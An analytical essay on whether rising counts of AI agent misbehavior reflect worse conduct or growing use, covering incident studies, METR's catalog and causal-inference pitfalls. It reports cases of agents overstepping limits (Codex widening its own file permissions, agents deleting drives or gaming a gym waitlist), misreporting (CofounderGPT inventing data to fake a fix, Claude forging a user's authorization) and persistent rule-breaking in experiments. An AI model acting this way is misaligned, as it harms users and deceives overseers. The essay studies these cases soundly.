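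The check shows that Opus 4.6 scores posts much as an expert would. But it can't show how many of the 698 incidents are genuine, because the researchers picked the 52 posts to include plenty of good examples, while only about one in 205 of the screened posts qualified. At that rate, if Opus 4.6 gave a score of 5 or more to just 0.2% of the posts that didn't deserve it, about 365 of the 895 qualifying posts would be mistakes. A sample of 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate of 0.2%. Having experts score a random sample of the 895 would be more informative.

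Errors of this kind wouldn't necessarily exaggerate the trend. Suppose 0.1% of screened posts qualified by mistake throughout the study. That would add about 31 false incidents in the first month and 53 in the last, since the number of screened posts grew. Without them, incidents would have risen from 34 to 266, or nearly eightfold. The mistakes would exaggerate the rise only if the error rate rose sharply over time, perhaps because later posts included longer and more convincing screenshots.

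Fake screenshots are another risk. The scoring instructions penalize jokes, promotions and implausible evidence. The researchers compare their data to the British scheme through which patients report side effects of medicines, where no single report is fully reliable but a sudden increase in reports can be worth investigating.

### Correcting for talk

The first and last months of the study are 32 days each, so the rise from 65 incidents to 319 is a rise from about 2 a day to 10. Chance can't explain this 4.9-fold increase, which has a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 7 even after allowing for incidents that come in clusters.

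People might simply have been talking about AI more. To check, the researchers compared the incidents with two other counts from X.

| Count | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
| Posts that passed screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Posts about AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |

Incidents grew far faster than either kind of post. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the daily counts and found that incidents grew by about 47% a month. When they added both kinds of post to the model, the remaining growth was about 27% a month, which would still multiply incidents by 2.6 between the first month and the last. So a general increase in complaints about AI doesn't account for all of the rise.

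These comparisons correct for how much people talk about AI, but not for how much they use agents. Suppose a thousand developers switch from a chatbot that suggests code to an agent that can run it. They may post about AI as often as before, but they now use a tool that can delete their files. Incidents would then rise relative to posts about AI, even though no model's propensity to misbehave had changed.

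The researchers write that their method can't determine how inclined models are to scheme, or reliably track changes in that inclination. Estimating it would require knowing in how many interactions a model could have schemed but did not.

### The break-even calculation

Even without that information, we can work out how much agent use would have to grow to explain the whole rise. If use grew by a factor of G between the first month and the last, the number of incidents per unit of use changed by:

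> 4.9 ÷ G

The rate is unchanged if use grew by a factor (G) of 4.9 between the two months. They are about 120 days apart, so use would have had to grow by almost 50% a month. Given the confidence interval for the rise in reported incidents, the value of G that leaves the rate unchanged could be anywhere from 3.4 to 7.

| Growth in agent use (G) | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | × 4.9 |
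| 2 | × 2.5 |
| 3 | × 1.6 |
| 4.9 | × 1 |
| 8 | × 0.6 |
| 11.4 | × 0.43 |

The last row uses a real figure, OpenAI's growth in agent work per researcher, though OpenAI's researchers are a poor stand-in for the users of X. If we treat that growth as a generous upper limit and no growth as the lower limit, the rate of incidents could have fallen by more than half or risen almost fivefold, so we can't tell whether it rose or fell.

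A useful estimate of G would cover the same months and kinds of user. The companies that sell coding agents have records of this, but the unit matters as much as the source. Subscriber counts would understate the growth if each subscriber also gave agents more to do. The amount of text that agents process would overstate it if newer agents spend more of that text on reasoning before each action. Runs or hours of agent work would be better, but neither measures how often an agent had a chance to misbehave.

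Even with an exact value of G, the calculation would not separate propensity from other causes of the rise, because it assumes that opportunities per unit of use, the completion rate and the chance of a report all stayed the same. Suppose use doubled, opportunities per unit of use rose by half and people became 1.7 times as likely to report what they saw. These changes would multiply reported incidents by 5.1, slightly more than the actual rise, with no change in propensity. None of them would be surprising in months when companies released several new agent models and OpenClaw gave many people their first agent with access to their email.

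Applying both corrections, by dividing 4.9 by G and then by the 1.7-fold growth in screened posts, would count some of the same growth twice and make agents look better behaved than the evidence warrants. Screened posts presumably increased in part because more people were using agents and had something to post about.

### The Observatory's later figures

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Observatory recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. Daily News' unsigned summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives 306 cases and a 93.67% increase, which implies about 158 cases in June.

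The July figure is no higher than the count at the end of the original study, although it was widely reported as a surge. There were 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March and 306 in the 31 days of July, or about 10 a day in both periods. June's rate was about half that. If incidents had kept growing by 47% a month after the study ended, July would have had around 2,000.

The yearly total also suggests that growth stopped. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents so far in 2026. Daily News puts the Observatory's total by August at 1,664, which may include the last months of 2025. Either way, the average is roughly six to eight incidents a day, below the rate in February and March.

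If the Observatory still counts incidents the way the original study did, we can apply the break-even calculation to these months too. Reported incidents in July were 0.96 times their level in the last month of the study, so if agent use has grown since then, reported incidents per unit of use fell. That would be good news if people were still as likely to report incidents, but users who were shocked by a deleted folder in February might not bother to post about one in July.

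News coverage may explain July's increase over June. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the coverage may have led people to look more closely at their own agents or to post cases they would otherwise have ignored. Daily counts would help test this, because publicity can't have started an increase that began before the story broke.

Incidents have also reportedly become more serious. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an AI-generated summary of the news coverage, mentions "worsening deception and misalignment". In the coverage, agents imitated their users' writing style to approve their own actions, and an OpenClaw agent removed someone from the waiting list for a popular gym class so that its user could have the place, without the user's knowledge. The original data included similar incidents. In one, Claude wrote itself a message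 authorizing the release of a website and then claimed that the user had sent it. A clear rise in the share of incidents scoring 6 or more, which was 26% in the study, would be much better evidence of worsening than new examples.

Eastern Eye also reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases and that the Observatory believes its figures are too low. Both points are probably right. Many developers can't share work transcripts because of confidentiality rules, and less technical users may not recognize what happened. But underreporting affects the trend only if the share of incidents reported changes. If people reported one incident in a thousand in both October and March, the 4.9-fold rise would be just as accurate as if they had reported every incident.

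### What other incident counts show

Databases that rely on news coverage have grown much more slowly. The AI Incident Database numbers each new case, so its growth can be calculated from those numbers. It added 101 cases from August to October 2025, judging by the range that Atherton (2025) gives. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 from May to July 2026. The numbers in between imply 217 cases over the six months from November to April, or about 108 every three months. So the database's growth hardly sped up during the months when the count on X rose almost fivefold.

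That doesn't refute the transcript study. The database covers every kind of harm involving AI, including deepfakes and fraud, and adds some events long after they happened. *Scheming in the wild* found that the database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that people had posted on X, so a sharp rise in deleted folders could have little effect on its total. But the fivefold rise comes from one platform and one method, and no independent count confirms it.

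Annual figures show steadier growth. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites the Stanford AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of about 55% each year. The paper interprets this rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can check that it is safe. This claim is about exposure and safeguards, and it could be true even if each new model behaved better than the last.

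The choice of denominator can reverse the trend. The OECD, which monitors AI incidents through news reports, says incidents are getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. On X, the share of screened posts that contained an incident tripled. Neither share is a rate of misbehavior, because both divide by the amount of publicity.

Publicity can also add to a count of incidents. The OECD's monitor lists news coverage of the Observatory's July figures as an AI incident, because the article described real harms.

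*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insurance for AI agents, compares incidents with use and reports a decline in the "usage-to-incidents ratio". Taken literally, that would mean incidents rose relative to use, but the paper's discussion of bias makes sense only if they fell. Its index combines the AI Incident Database with company disclosures, banned accounts and reports to a child-protection organization, so much of it concerns people misusing AI rather than agents acting against their users' wishes. The index therefore doesn't show whether the same decline applies to agent misbehavior such as deleted folders and false reports.

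The paper is more useful on reporting bias, which it predicts will work in two directions. People report more incidents when AI gets more attention, which tends to grow with use. But as AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage. According to the paper, the second effect is probably much larger in the AI Incident Database. If so, a count based on news coverage will increasingly understate the number of incidents, and part of a fall in the rate may only reflect reduced coverage. The same could be happening on X, although anyone there can post a screenshot without an editor having to find the story interesting.

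### METR's catalog of 44 incidents

METR's collection is much smaller than the Observatory's but has more detail about each case. METR lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intentions. It grades each one for overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection).

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of models that companies shared | 18 |
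| Anthropic's published safety documents | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Private disclosures by companies | 2 |

METR chose the 18 cases from its own tests because they seemed the most interesting after a quick review of more than 100 instances of cheating. It found the 24 public cases by having an AI agent search documents, and included every incident the documents described in enough detail. It left out tests designed to provoke bad behavior.

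The collection shows that certain behaviors happen and how serious the known cases are. In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. In 5, it took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer inspection. This information helps a company decide what its safeguards have to withstand, and even one well-documented case can show that a safeguard is needed.

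METR's list of incidents can't show how often AI agents misbehave. Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public incidents, 13 of them involving Claude Mythos Preview. This could mean that Anthropic's agents misbehave more, or that Anthropic publishes more about the misbehavior it finds. A company that disclosed nothing would have no public incidents on the list. The length of the list can't show a trend either, since METR adds incidents as it finds them, and a more thorough search would make the list longer.

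METR also reports that none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is reassuring about the known incidents, but it partly reflects selection, because nobody could have listed an incident if the agent had successfully erased the evidence. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

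Companies' disclosures have the same limitation. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a review of recent incidents, quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". Only one of the incident reports it examines, AISI's report on the 122 runs of a hacking challenge, included a measure of exposure.

### Who reads the rise in which way

The interpretation that has attracted the most attention is that agents' behavior is getting worse. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a "concerning convergence of behaviors" in the incidents of summer 2026, including deception and unauthorized acquisition of resources. Shaffer Shane is more restrained, telling reporters there is evidence that such behavior is already happening in the real world, which counters the view that it happens only in tests.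 His study supports that claim well, but he and his coauthors acknowledge that it doesn't show that a given agent in a given situation is more likely to misbehave than a year ago.

Reported incidents grew faster than other posts, which gives this reading some support. If the only change were that more people complained about AI, the share of complaints containing good evidence should have stayed about the same, but it tripled. However, wider use of agents would also raise that share, because an agent's misbehavior leaves more visible evidence than a chatbot's wrong answer.

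Tech Jack Solutions, a trade site, argues that the fivefold rise closely tracks companies' adoption of agents in late 2025, and that the agents' underlying behavior may be relatively stable. For this to be true, adoption would have to have grown by about the break-even factor, or by less if each agent also had more opportunities to misbehave. The argument is plausible, but no one can check it without a number for G.

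As AI use spreads, it can also become riskier. An expert quoted by Common Dreams blames exaggerated marketing for encouraging people to deploy AI in "riskier and riskier real-world use cases". In the accounting identity, such deployments add opportunities for misbehavior and make the average opportunity more dangerous. An agent equally prone to misbehave in every situation would then cause more incidents and more serious ones.

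No researcher seems to argue that changed reporting explains the whole rise, but Shaffer Shane and his coauthors list it as a possible cause, and it could take a form that their two comparisons wouldn't detect. The scoring requires a transcript or screenshot, so a post that only describes an incident normally gets 0. If users learned from viral cases that people are more likely to believe a post with a screenshot, more posts would qualify even if the number of complaints stayed the same. The researchers mention that high-quality evidence may be getting more attention.

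Others think people are mistaking ordinary malfunctions for scheming. The computer scientist Newport makes this case in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, though about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 rather than the posts on X. He argues that language models produce text that is plausible given their training but doesn't necessarily respect human norms. This can lead a chatbot to invent a quotation, or lead to an attack on the wrong server when software repeatedly carries out whatever the model writes for days without supervision. Newport blames the companies for building agents this way and sees no sign that the systems are developing agendas of their own.

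The transcript study contains cases that fit this description. In one of its 698 incidents, a script for deleting bookmarks removed about ten times as many as intended. In another, a user asked Google's coding agent Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased an entire drive, including years of photographs. According to the study, the agent misinterpreted the instruction, which makes this a mistake and not misbehavior. The study still included it, although the scoring instructions were to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. The researchers also accept that limited ability might better explain some of the most harmful incidents, such as a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business after an agent decided to delete and recreate an environment.

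Other cases are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's coding agent Codex noted in its reasoning that it was allowed only to read files, then gave itself wider permissions and wrote one. An agent called CofounderGPT invented data to make a bug look fixed and said it wanted the user to stop being angry. An agent's account of its reasons may be unreliable, but Codex widened its permissions and CofounderGPT invented data whether or not their accounts are accurate.

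Newport's argument is about motive rather than conduct, so he could be right even if the propensity to misbehave were rising. He also doubts that companies' training methods can instill complicated norms. That is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's decoy test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in more than half of its runs and GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models ran in the kind of loop he describes, so unless Astra detected the trap, something about how OpenAI built that model made a large difference.

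Even people with the best access to an incident can change their minds about its cause. *Deviant Machines* recounts that Anthropic first attributed its own agents' attacks on outside organizations more to operational mistakes and the software around the models than to misalignment. One reason was that the models had written that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward believing this. The agents' actions were never in question. Anthropic had full transcripts and still revised its explanation within two months, so we can't expect a scoring model that sees one screenshot to get every case right.

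Mistaking ordinary errors for misbehavior could explain the rise only if errors made up a growing share of reported incidents. If they were 40% of incidents in both October and March, actual misbehavior would still have risen 4.9-fold. Their share could have grown if many new and inexperienced users gave agents vague instructions and broad permissions.

### Data that would separate the readings

The readings make different predictions, and some of them could be checked with data that already exists.

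| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Worse conduct | Newer models misbehave more often than older ones when given the same tasks and permissions |
| Wider use | Reports about each model rise and fall with the amount of work people give it |
| Changed reporting | Posts increase while a random sample of company logs shows a steady rate |
| Mislabeled errors | Most incidents turn out to be misunderstandings once someone reads the full transcript |

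The simplest check is to track reports about a single model version over time. A released model generally keeps the same internal settings until the company replaces it, so its propensity to misbehave in a given situation can't rise from one month to the next. If reports about that version tripled, the cause would have to be more use, different tasks, new surrounding software or a change in reporting. The researchers could try this on their existing data, because the scoring step already records which AI model each post mentions or shows. But many users name only "Claude" or "Gemini" without giving the version, and people often abandon a model when its successor comes out.

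The same data could show how much of the rise depends on OpenClaw. Many of the study's examples from February and March 2026 involve it, and it hardly existed in the first month. If the rise were much smaller with OpenClaw incidents excluded, that would suggest new opportunities helped cause it, because OpenClaw runs on models that people could already use in other ways.

To measure changes in reporting, researchers could ask a few hundred developers to log every incident, including those they would not normally post about. The share of logged incidents that also appeared on X would show how complete the public count is, and repeating the exercise six months later would show whether that share had changed. The developers could also log how many hours their agents worked, which would give a value of G for at least one group of users. Taking part would probably make them watch their agents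 more closely than usual, but it would do so in both periods.

The companies could provide the most direct evidence by drawing random samples of runs from October and March, applying the same definition of misbehavior to both, and having reviewers check a portion of the results by hand. If 0.1% of runs contained misbehavior in October and 0.2% in March, a company would need about 23,500 runs from each month for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Samples that large are feasible with an automated monitor, since OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks to compare Astra with Sol.

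## Whether the correction answers the right question

Whether to correct the count depends on what someone wants to know. Random samples of company logs could show whether agents misbehave more often per run or per opportunity than they used to. Total harm could have grown tenfold even if those rates were flat, though a developer might still reasonably conclude that the agents' conduct hadn't changed. Training could also have taught agents to find more opportunities without changing the rate at each one.

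### The argument for correcting

The case for discounting the rise in reported incidents has four steps:

1. The number of reported incidents depends on how much people use agents and how capable the agents are, as well as on the agents' propensity to misbehave.
2. Use and capability have both risen.
3. Reported incidents would therefore have risen even at a constant propensity.
4. So the rise is not evidence that agents have a worse disposition than before.

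Several researchers defend the general approach. Lin and colleagues argue that exposure is part of what an evaluation measures, not a secondary correction. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) converts incident counts into rates using a separate measure of exposure for each technology. For self-driving cars, it uses miles driven in California. For deepfakes, it uses a weaker proxy, the number of people who have starred the main open-source programs on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It also uses Google search trends to distinguish real changes in risk from bursts of public attention.

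The first two steps are sound. Use and capability both affect factors in the accounting identity, and there is good evidence that both have risen. But it doesn't follow that reported incidents should have risen too, because greater capability can also lower the count. Suppose people give agents twice as many tasks, but newer agents get stuck half as often. If agents cheat only when stuck, they have the same number of opportunities to cheat, and at a constant propensity the number of incidents stays the same. The conclusion follows only if the changes that raise the count outweigh those that lower it. That is probably true given how fast use has grown, but it depends on the size of each change.

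The last step has a bigger gap. We might expect some rise and still get a larger one than we expected. To find out whether propensity rose, we can extend the break-even calculation from agent use to every cause except propensity:

> change in propensity = change in reports ÷ change that everything else would have produced

Reports on X rose 4.9-fold. Suppose an analyst estimates that factors other than propensity would have multiplied them by 5, and is 95% sure that this is right to within a factor of two. Propensity then probably changed very little. But the 95% interval for the factor by which it changed, which also allows for chance variation in the reports, runs from 0.45 to 2.1, so propensity could have halved or doubled. If the analyst's estimate were 3 instead of 5, propensity would seem to have risen by about 60%, with an interval from 0.75 to 3.6. Nobody has published an estimate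 for agents even this precise.

The claim that agents are no worse than before and the claim that they are worse are both about magnitudes, and neither has numbers to support it. *Scheming in the wild* suggests that models may become more capable of scheming as they get better at long tasks, and less inclined to scheme as alignment techniques improve, but calls both assumptions unproven.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives magnitudes for AI as a whole, and its finding that use is growing faster than incidents held up under extensive sensitivity tests. But it calls the conclusion "directional but not definitive", and its usage index comes mainly from consumer products, which provide little evidence about agents at work.

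### Harm depends on the total

The main objection to correcting is that people suffer the total harm, whatever the rate. If propensity stays constant while exposure grows, the danger grows. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked example, although it concerns chatbots rather than agents. It estimates in how many conversations US users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

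| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The share of chatbot conversations that went badly is roughly estimated to have fallen sharply, while the number rose by 1.6 million. The estimated fall in the share is based on OpenAI's grading of its own models' answers, which the paper applies to every chatbot. Given this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell at 58.6%, and the chance that both rose at 9.8%, leaving the rest unclassified.

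The same arithmetic applies to agents. If an agent destroys a company database in one run in a million, a million runs a month will destroy about one database a month, and a hundred million runs will destroy about a hundred. To keep the total steady despite that growth, developers would have to cut the rate per run a hundredfold. A constant rate is even less reassuring when a single event would be a disaster. At a risk of one in a billion per run, a million runs carry a 0.1% chance of at least one disaster, but a billion runs carry a 63% chance.

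Defenders of the correction can accept all of this and reply that the total shows how much harm occurs but not why, and that the right response depends on the cause. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that limits on deployment or access may work best when exposure drives the harm, while a rise in harm per use calls for attention to its cause. The Indian Express, in its account of an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, similarly says that weak containment calls for stronger security and badly specified objectives call for better alignment. It adds that the case for slowing AI development becomes much stronger only if agents start to defeat serious attempts to control them.

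A rising total can also mislead if agents are replacing something worse. Suppose people accidentally destroy a database once in every 200,000 jobs, and agents that take over those jobs destroy one once in every million. The number of databases destroyed by agents will rise from zero while the number destroyed overall falls. Mengesha and colleagues therefore say a full analysis must look at net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus any harm it prevents.

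The reply justifies measuring the rate, but not using a flat rate as reassurance about public safety. Attributing incidents to exposure alone doesn't excuse companies either, because they decide how widely to deploy their agents and what access to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies should be responsible for the harm their agents do, even if it is unintended.

### Some traits are both skills and dispositions

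Persistence, the tendency to keep working on a task after early attempts fail, makes agents more useful but also more likely to get around a rule that blocks them. Resourcefulness and the habit of looking for ways past an obstacle have the same two effects. If training instills one of these traits and an evaluator then corrects misbehavior rates for capability, the correction removes part of the training's effect.

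Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, produced both effects with one set of instructions. They gave agents three tasks that were impossible to complete without breaking a documented rule. In one, the agent had to shrink a collection of records below a size limit, which it could do only by deleting records under a legal hold. In some runs, the experimenters told the agent to see the task through and to keep going each time it tried to stop early, up to six times.

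| | Without the persistence prompts | With the persistence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations, three open-weight models | 38.9% of runs | 68.8% of runs |
| Rule violations, one commercial model | 0% of runs | 27.1% of runs |
| Valid solutions to hard optimization problems, open-weight models | 60.0% of runs | 78.9% of runs |

The same prompts led to better work on one set of tasks and worse conduct on another. On the optimization problems, agents also made 2.5 times as many tool calls. We can't combine that figure with the violation rates, because they come from different tasks. But it shows that an evaluator who divided by tool calls would be dividing by a number the prompts had changed.

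The persistence in this experiment came from prompts, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that persistence from training works the same way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) suggests that trained persistence can have similar effects. When earlier models met a restriction in their environment, they stopped and returned to the user. A newer model, which OpenAI had trained for long-running work, often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the environment meant to contain it.

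A skill can also improve conduct. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that a model trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. Correcting for this skill would hide a real improvement in behavior.

The best reply to this objection is that the right test can separate traits that usually go together. In some runs by Lee and colleagues, a simulated user asked the agent to justify its last action before continuing. Even with the persistence prompts still in place, the open-weight models' violation rate fell to 41.7%, close to the rate without the prompts. These agents did about as well on the optimization problems as agents whose users asked nothing, so the benefits of persistence didn't depend on breaking rules.

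An evaluator could test this more directly by giving an agent two obstacles that look equally hard to get past, a technical fault and a rule. A persistent agent with a good disposition would keep working on the fault but stop at the rule. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* uses only easy questions, which wouldn't help here because an agent doesn't need to persist when its first attempt succeeds.

The objection is therefore strong against dividing by a capability score or a number of steps, but much weaker against tests that vary the situation.

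### Agents partly choose their own exposure

Agents also influence how long they run and what they try. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained copies of a small model to imitate recordings of another model's work. The copies differed only in how much of each recording they learned from. Increasing this from about 12,000 tokens (pieces of text) to about 16,000 barely changed the number of successful attempts (110 compared with 111), but the successful runs averaged 12.7 rounds of interaction instead of 10.8. Dang and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of over-persistence.

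They didn't measure misbehavior. But if the risk per round were small and the same for both copies, the longer runs would contain about 18% more misbehavior, and training would have caused all of the increase. Dividing by the number of rounds would make the two copies look equally well behaved.

An average over all steps can also miss a change that affects only some of them. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) studied training that uses rewards to improve an agent's behavior over many steps. The training didn't consistently improve the quality of individual actions, and its benefits were greater after errors and late in long runs. If training affects misbehavior just as unevenly, an average taken mostly over routine steps will hardly change.

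Counting agent-created opportunities separately helps if the agent searched for a loophole. This is harder to do if the agent just kept working, because some of the extra steps will have been good work.

### Direct and total effects

The objections about persistence and self-chosen exposure have a common statistical form. Training can affect misbehavior along at least two paths:

> training → conduct at each opportunity → misbehavior
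>
> training → longer runs, more skill → more opportunities → misbehavior

The number of opportunities is a mediator, the statistical term for a variable in the middle of such a path. The total effect of training includes both paths. Holding the number of opportunities fixed removes the effect through the second path and leaves only a direct effect.

In the hypothetical example below, new training makes agents less likely to misbehave at each opportunity but also more persistent, so they encounter three times as many opportunities.

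| | Opportunities per 100 runs | Chance of an attempt at each | Attempts per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old training | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| New training | 600 | 1.5% | 9 |
| New conduct, old number of opportunities | 200 | 1.5% | 3 |
| Old conduct, new number of opportunities | 600 | 2% | 12 |

The total effect of the new training is 5 more attempts per 100 runs. Its direct effect is 1 fewer attempt with opportunities held at 200, and 3 fewer with them held at 600. An evaluator who divides attempts by opportunities will prefer the new training, and one who divides by runs will prefer the old, though both have calculated correctly.

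Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of direct effect. A "controlled" direct effect is the effect a change would have if someone set the mediator to a chosen value. A "natural" direct effect is the effect it would have if the mediator stayed at the value it would have had without the change. Here the natural direct effect is 1 fewer attempt, because agents with the old training meet 200 opportunities.

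The natural indirect effect, which comes from changing only the number of opportunities, is 8 more attempts (12 − 4). Adding the two natural effects gives 7 instead of the total effect of 5, because better conduct prevents more attempts when there are more opportunities. Pearl's formula gets the right total by subtracting the direct effect of the reverse change from the indirect effect. Returning to the old conduct with 600 opportunities would add 3 attempts, so the total is 8 − 3 = 5.

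The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that a controlled direct effect can't be used to recover the indirect effect. So even a perfectly measured rate of misbehavior per opportunity won't show how much misbehavior came from the extra opportunities.

Epidemiologists call correcting for a mediator "overadjustment" when the goal is to estimate the total effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026) show in *Not always towards the null* that overadjustment can exaggerate an effect or reverse its direction, though many assume it can only make the effect look smaller. In their simulated example, more education raises women's risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall, but by 13 points after adjusting for smoking. More educated women in the simulation smoke less, which protects them, and the adjustment removes that protection from the estimate. In the example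 of the two training methods, adjusting for opportunities changes the difference from 5 more attempts to 1 or 3 fewer.

Exposure isn't always a mediator. If a company cuts its prices and use doubles, the agents' training didn't cause the extra runs, and dividing by runs correctly removes them from a comparison. Growth is harder to classify when it happens because people trust a better agent with more work. Training can affect the workload in this way only after release, because in a laboratory the testers assign the tasks. A company that wants to know the full consequences of a release should include the extra work.

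### When the correction adds a bias

An evaluator who wants the direct effect can still mismeasure it by selecting runs based on something that happened during them. For example, they might try to adjust for differences in skill by looking only at runs in which the agent got stuck. In an invented case, two models attempt the same 200 tasks, 100 hard but solvable and 100 impossible.

| | Old model | New model |
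|---|---|---|
| Solvable tasks on which it gets stuck | 100 | 20 |
| Cheating when stuck on a solvable task | 10% | 10% |
| Impossible tasks on which it gets stuck | 100 | 100 |
| Cheating when stuck on an impossible task | 30% | 30% |
| Cheating among all stuck runs | 20% | 27% |

The two models are equally likely to cheat when stuck on the same kind of task. The new model has a higher cheating rate among stuck runs only because it solved most of the solvable tasks, so a larger share of its stuck runs are on impossible tasks. It cheats on fewer tasks overall, 32 compared with 40.

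Getting stuck is a collider (a common effect of two causes) because it depends on both the model's skill and the nature of the task. Comparing only stuck runs creates a link between skill and the nature of the task that didn't exist in the full set of runs. The nature of the task also affects cheating, so the comparison is biased. Smit and colleagues warn that this can happen whenever someone adjusts for a mediator but not for another variable that affects both the mediator and the outcome. In their breast cancer simulation, adjusting this way could push the estimate even further from the truth.

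Evaluators can avoid the problem by reporting solvable and impossible tasks separately, if they know which are which. Otherwise, it is safer to impose a condition on every run than to compare only the runs that happen to meet it. For example, giving both models only impossible tasks ensures that they get stuck on every run. Likewise, evaluators can fairly hold run length fixed by stopping every run at 50 steps. Comparing only the runs that ended within 50 steps would be unfair, because the models may finish early on different kinds of task.

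### Which figure suits which decision

The right figure depends on what the person making the decision can change. The table continues the example of the two training methods, on the assumption that agents with the old training perform 10,000 runs a year, agents with the new training perform 50,000, and half of all attempts cause harm.

| Who is deciding | Figure needed | Old training | New training |
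|---|---|---|---|
| Developer choosing a training method | Attempts per 100 runs on the same tasks, with run length left to the agent | 4 | 9 |
| Operator who can limit agents to 2 opportunities per run | Attempts per 100 runs under that limit | 4 | 3 |
| Regulator tracking public harm | Harmful acts in the year | 200 | 2,250 |

A developer comparing training methods needs the total effect, because the company will release the agent with all its habits, including how long it keeps trying. Both agents should get the same tasks, and the developer should report honest successes alongside misbehavior, since an agent that gives up immediately will never cheat. A developer who looked only at the rate per opportunity would pick the new training and release an agent that misbehaves more than twice as often per run. The rate per opportunity still helps the developer work out what to fix. Here it fell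 with the new training, so the developer should look at why the agent now meets so many more opportunities.

An operator, such as a company using the agent for its own work, can't retrain the agent but can limit its runs, remove tools or require approval. *BayesGmed* (2022), which describes software for this kind of analysis, says controlled direct effects are relevant when an intervention can hold the mediator at a set value. The operator therefore needs the misbehavior rate under the permissions it plans to grant and an estimate of the damage if an attempt succeeds. In the example, the operator should choose the new agent if it can enforce the limit and the old one if it can't.

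The operator should also test the agent under the supervision it will actually get. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the open-weight models broke rules in 65.3% of runs when the user expressed trust and told them to carry on, compared with 41.7% when the user asked for reasons.

Some operators can't predict at all what conditions their agents will face, for example because the agents will deal with other organizations' agents on the open internet. Reid and colleagues say that the more uncertain those conditions are, the more the operator has to rely on evaluating capability. That means setting permissions according to what the agent could do if it tried. METR keeps means, motive and opportunity apart in its risk assessments, which makes it possible to judge an agent's means without settling its motive.

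A regulator tracking public harm needs to know total harm, with more weight on severe cases. It also needs to know exposure and harm per use to choose a response. Mengesha and colleagues use the trends in exposure and harm per use to define four categories. Harm is "escalating" if both are rising, "receding" if both are falling, "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, and "concentrating" if exposure is falling but harm per use is rising. The categories leave out the amount of harm, so they warn that a concentrating harm at a high level may be more urgent than an escalating one at a low level.

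Rates are least useful to a regulator for the rarest and most severe harms, because estimating those rates takes so much exposure. According to Lin and colleagues, showing a difference in safety between self-driving systems would take hundreds of millions of miles. A published comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covered 7.14 million miles. That comparison was possible only because Waymo knew how far its cars had driven, which public crash databases don't record.

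Companies that run agents also hold the data needed to calculate a misbehavior rate, but they have an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues don't think this invalidates a company's own analysis, but they want the company to disclose its definitions and assumptions, and independent researchers to replicate the analysis where possible. For agents, a regulator could require companies to report runs and hours of work, and have outside reviewers decide what counts as misbehavior in a random sample of the logs.
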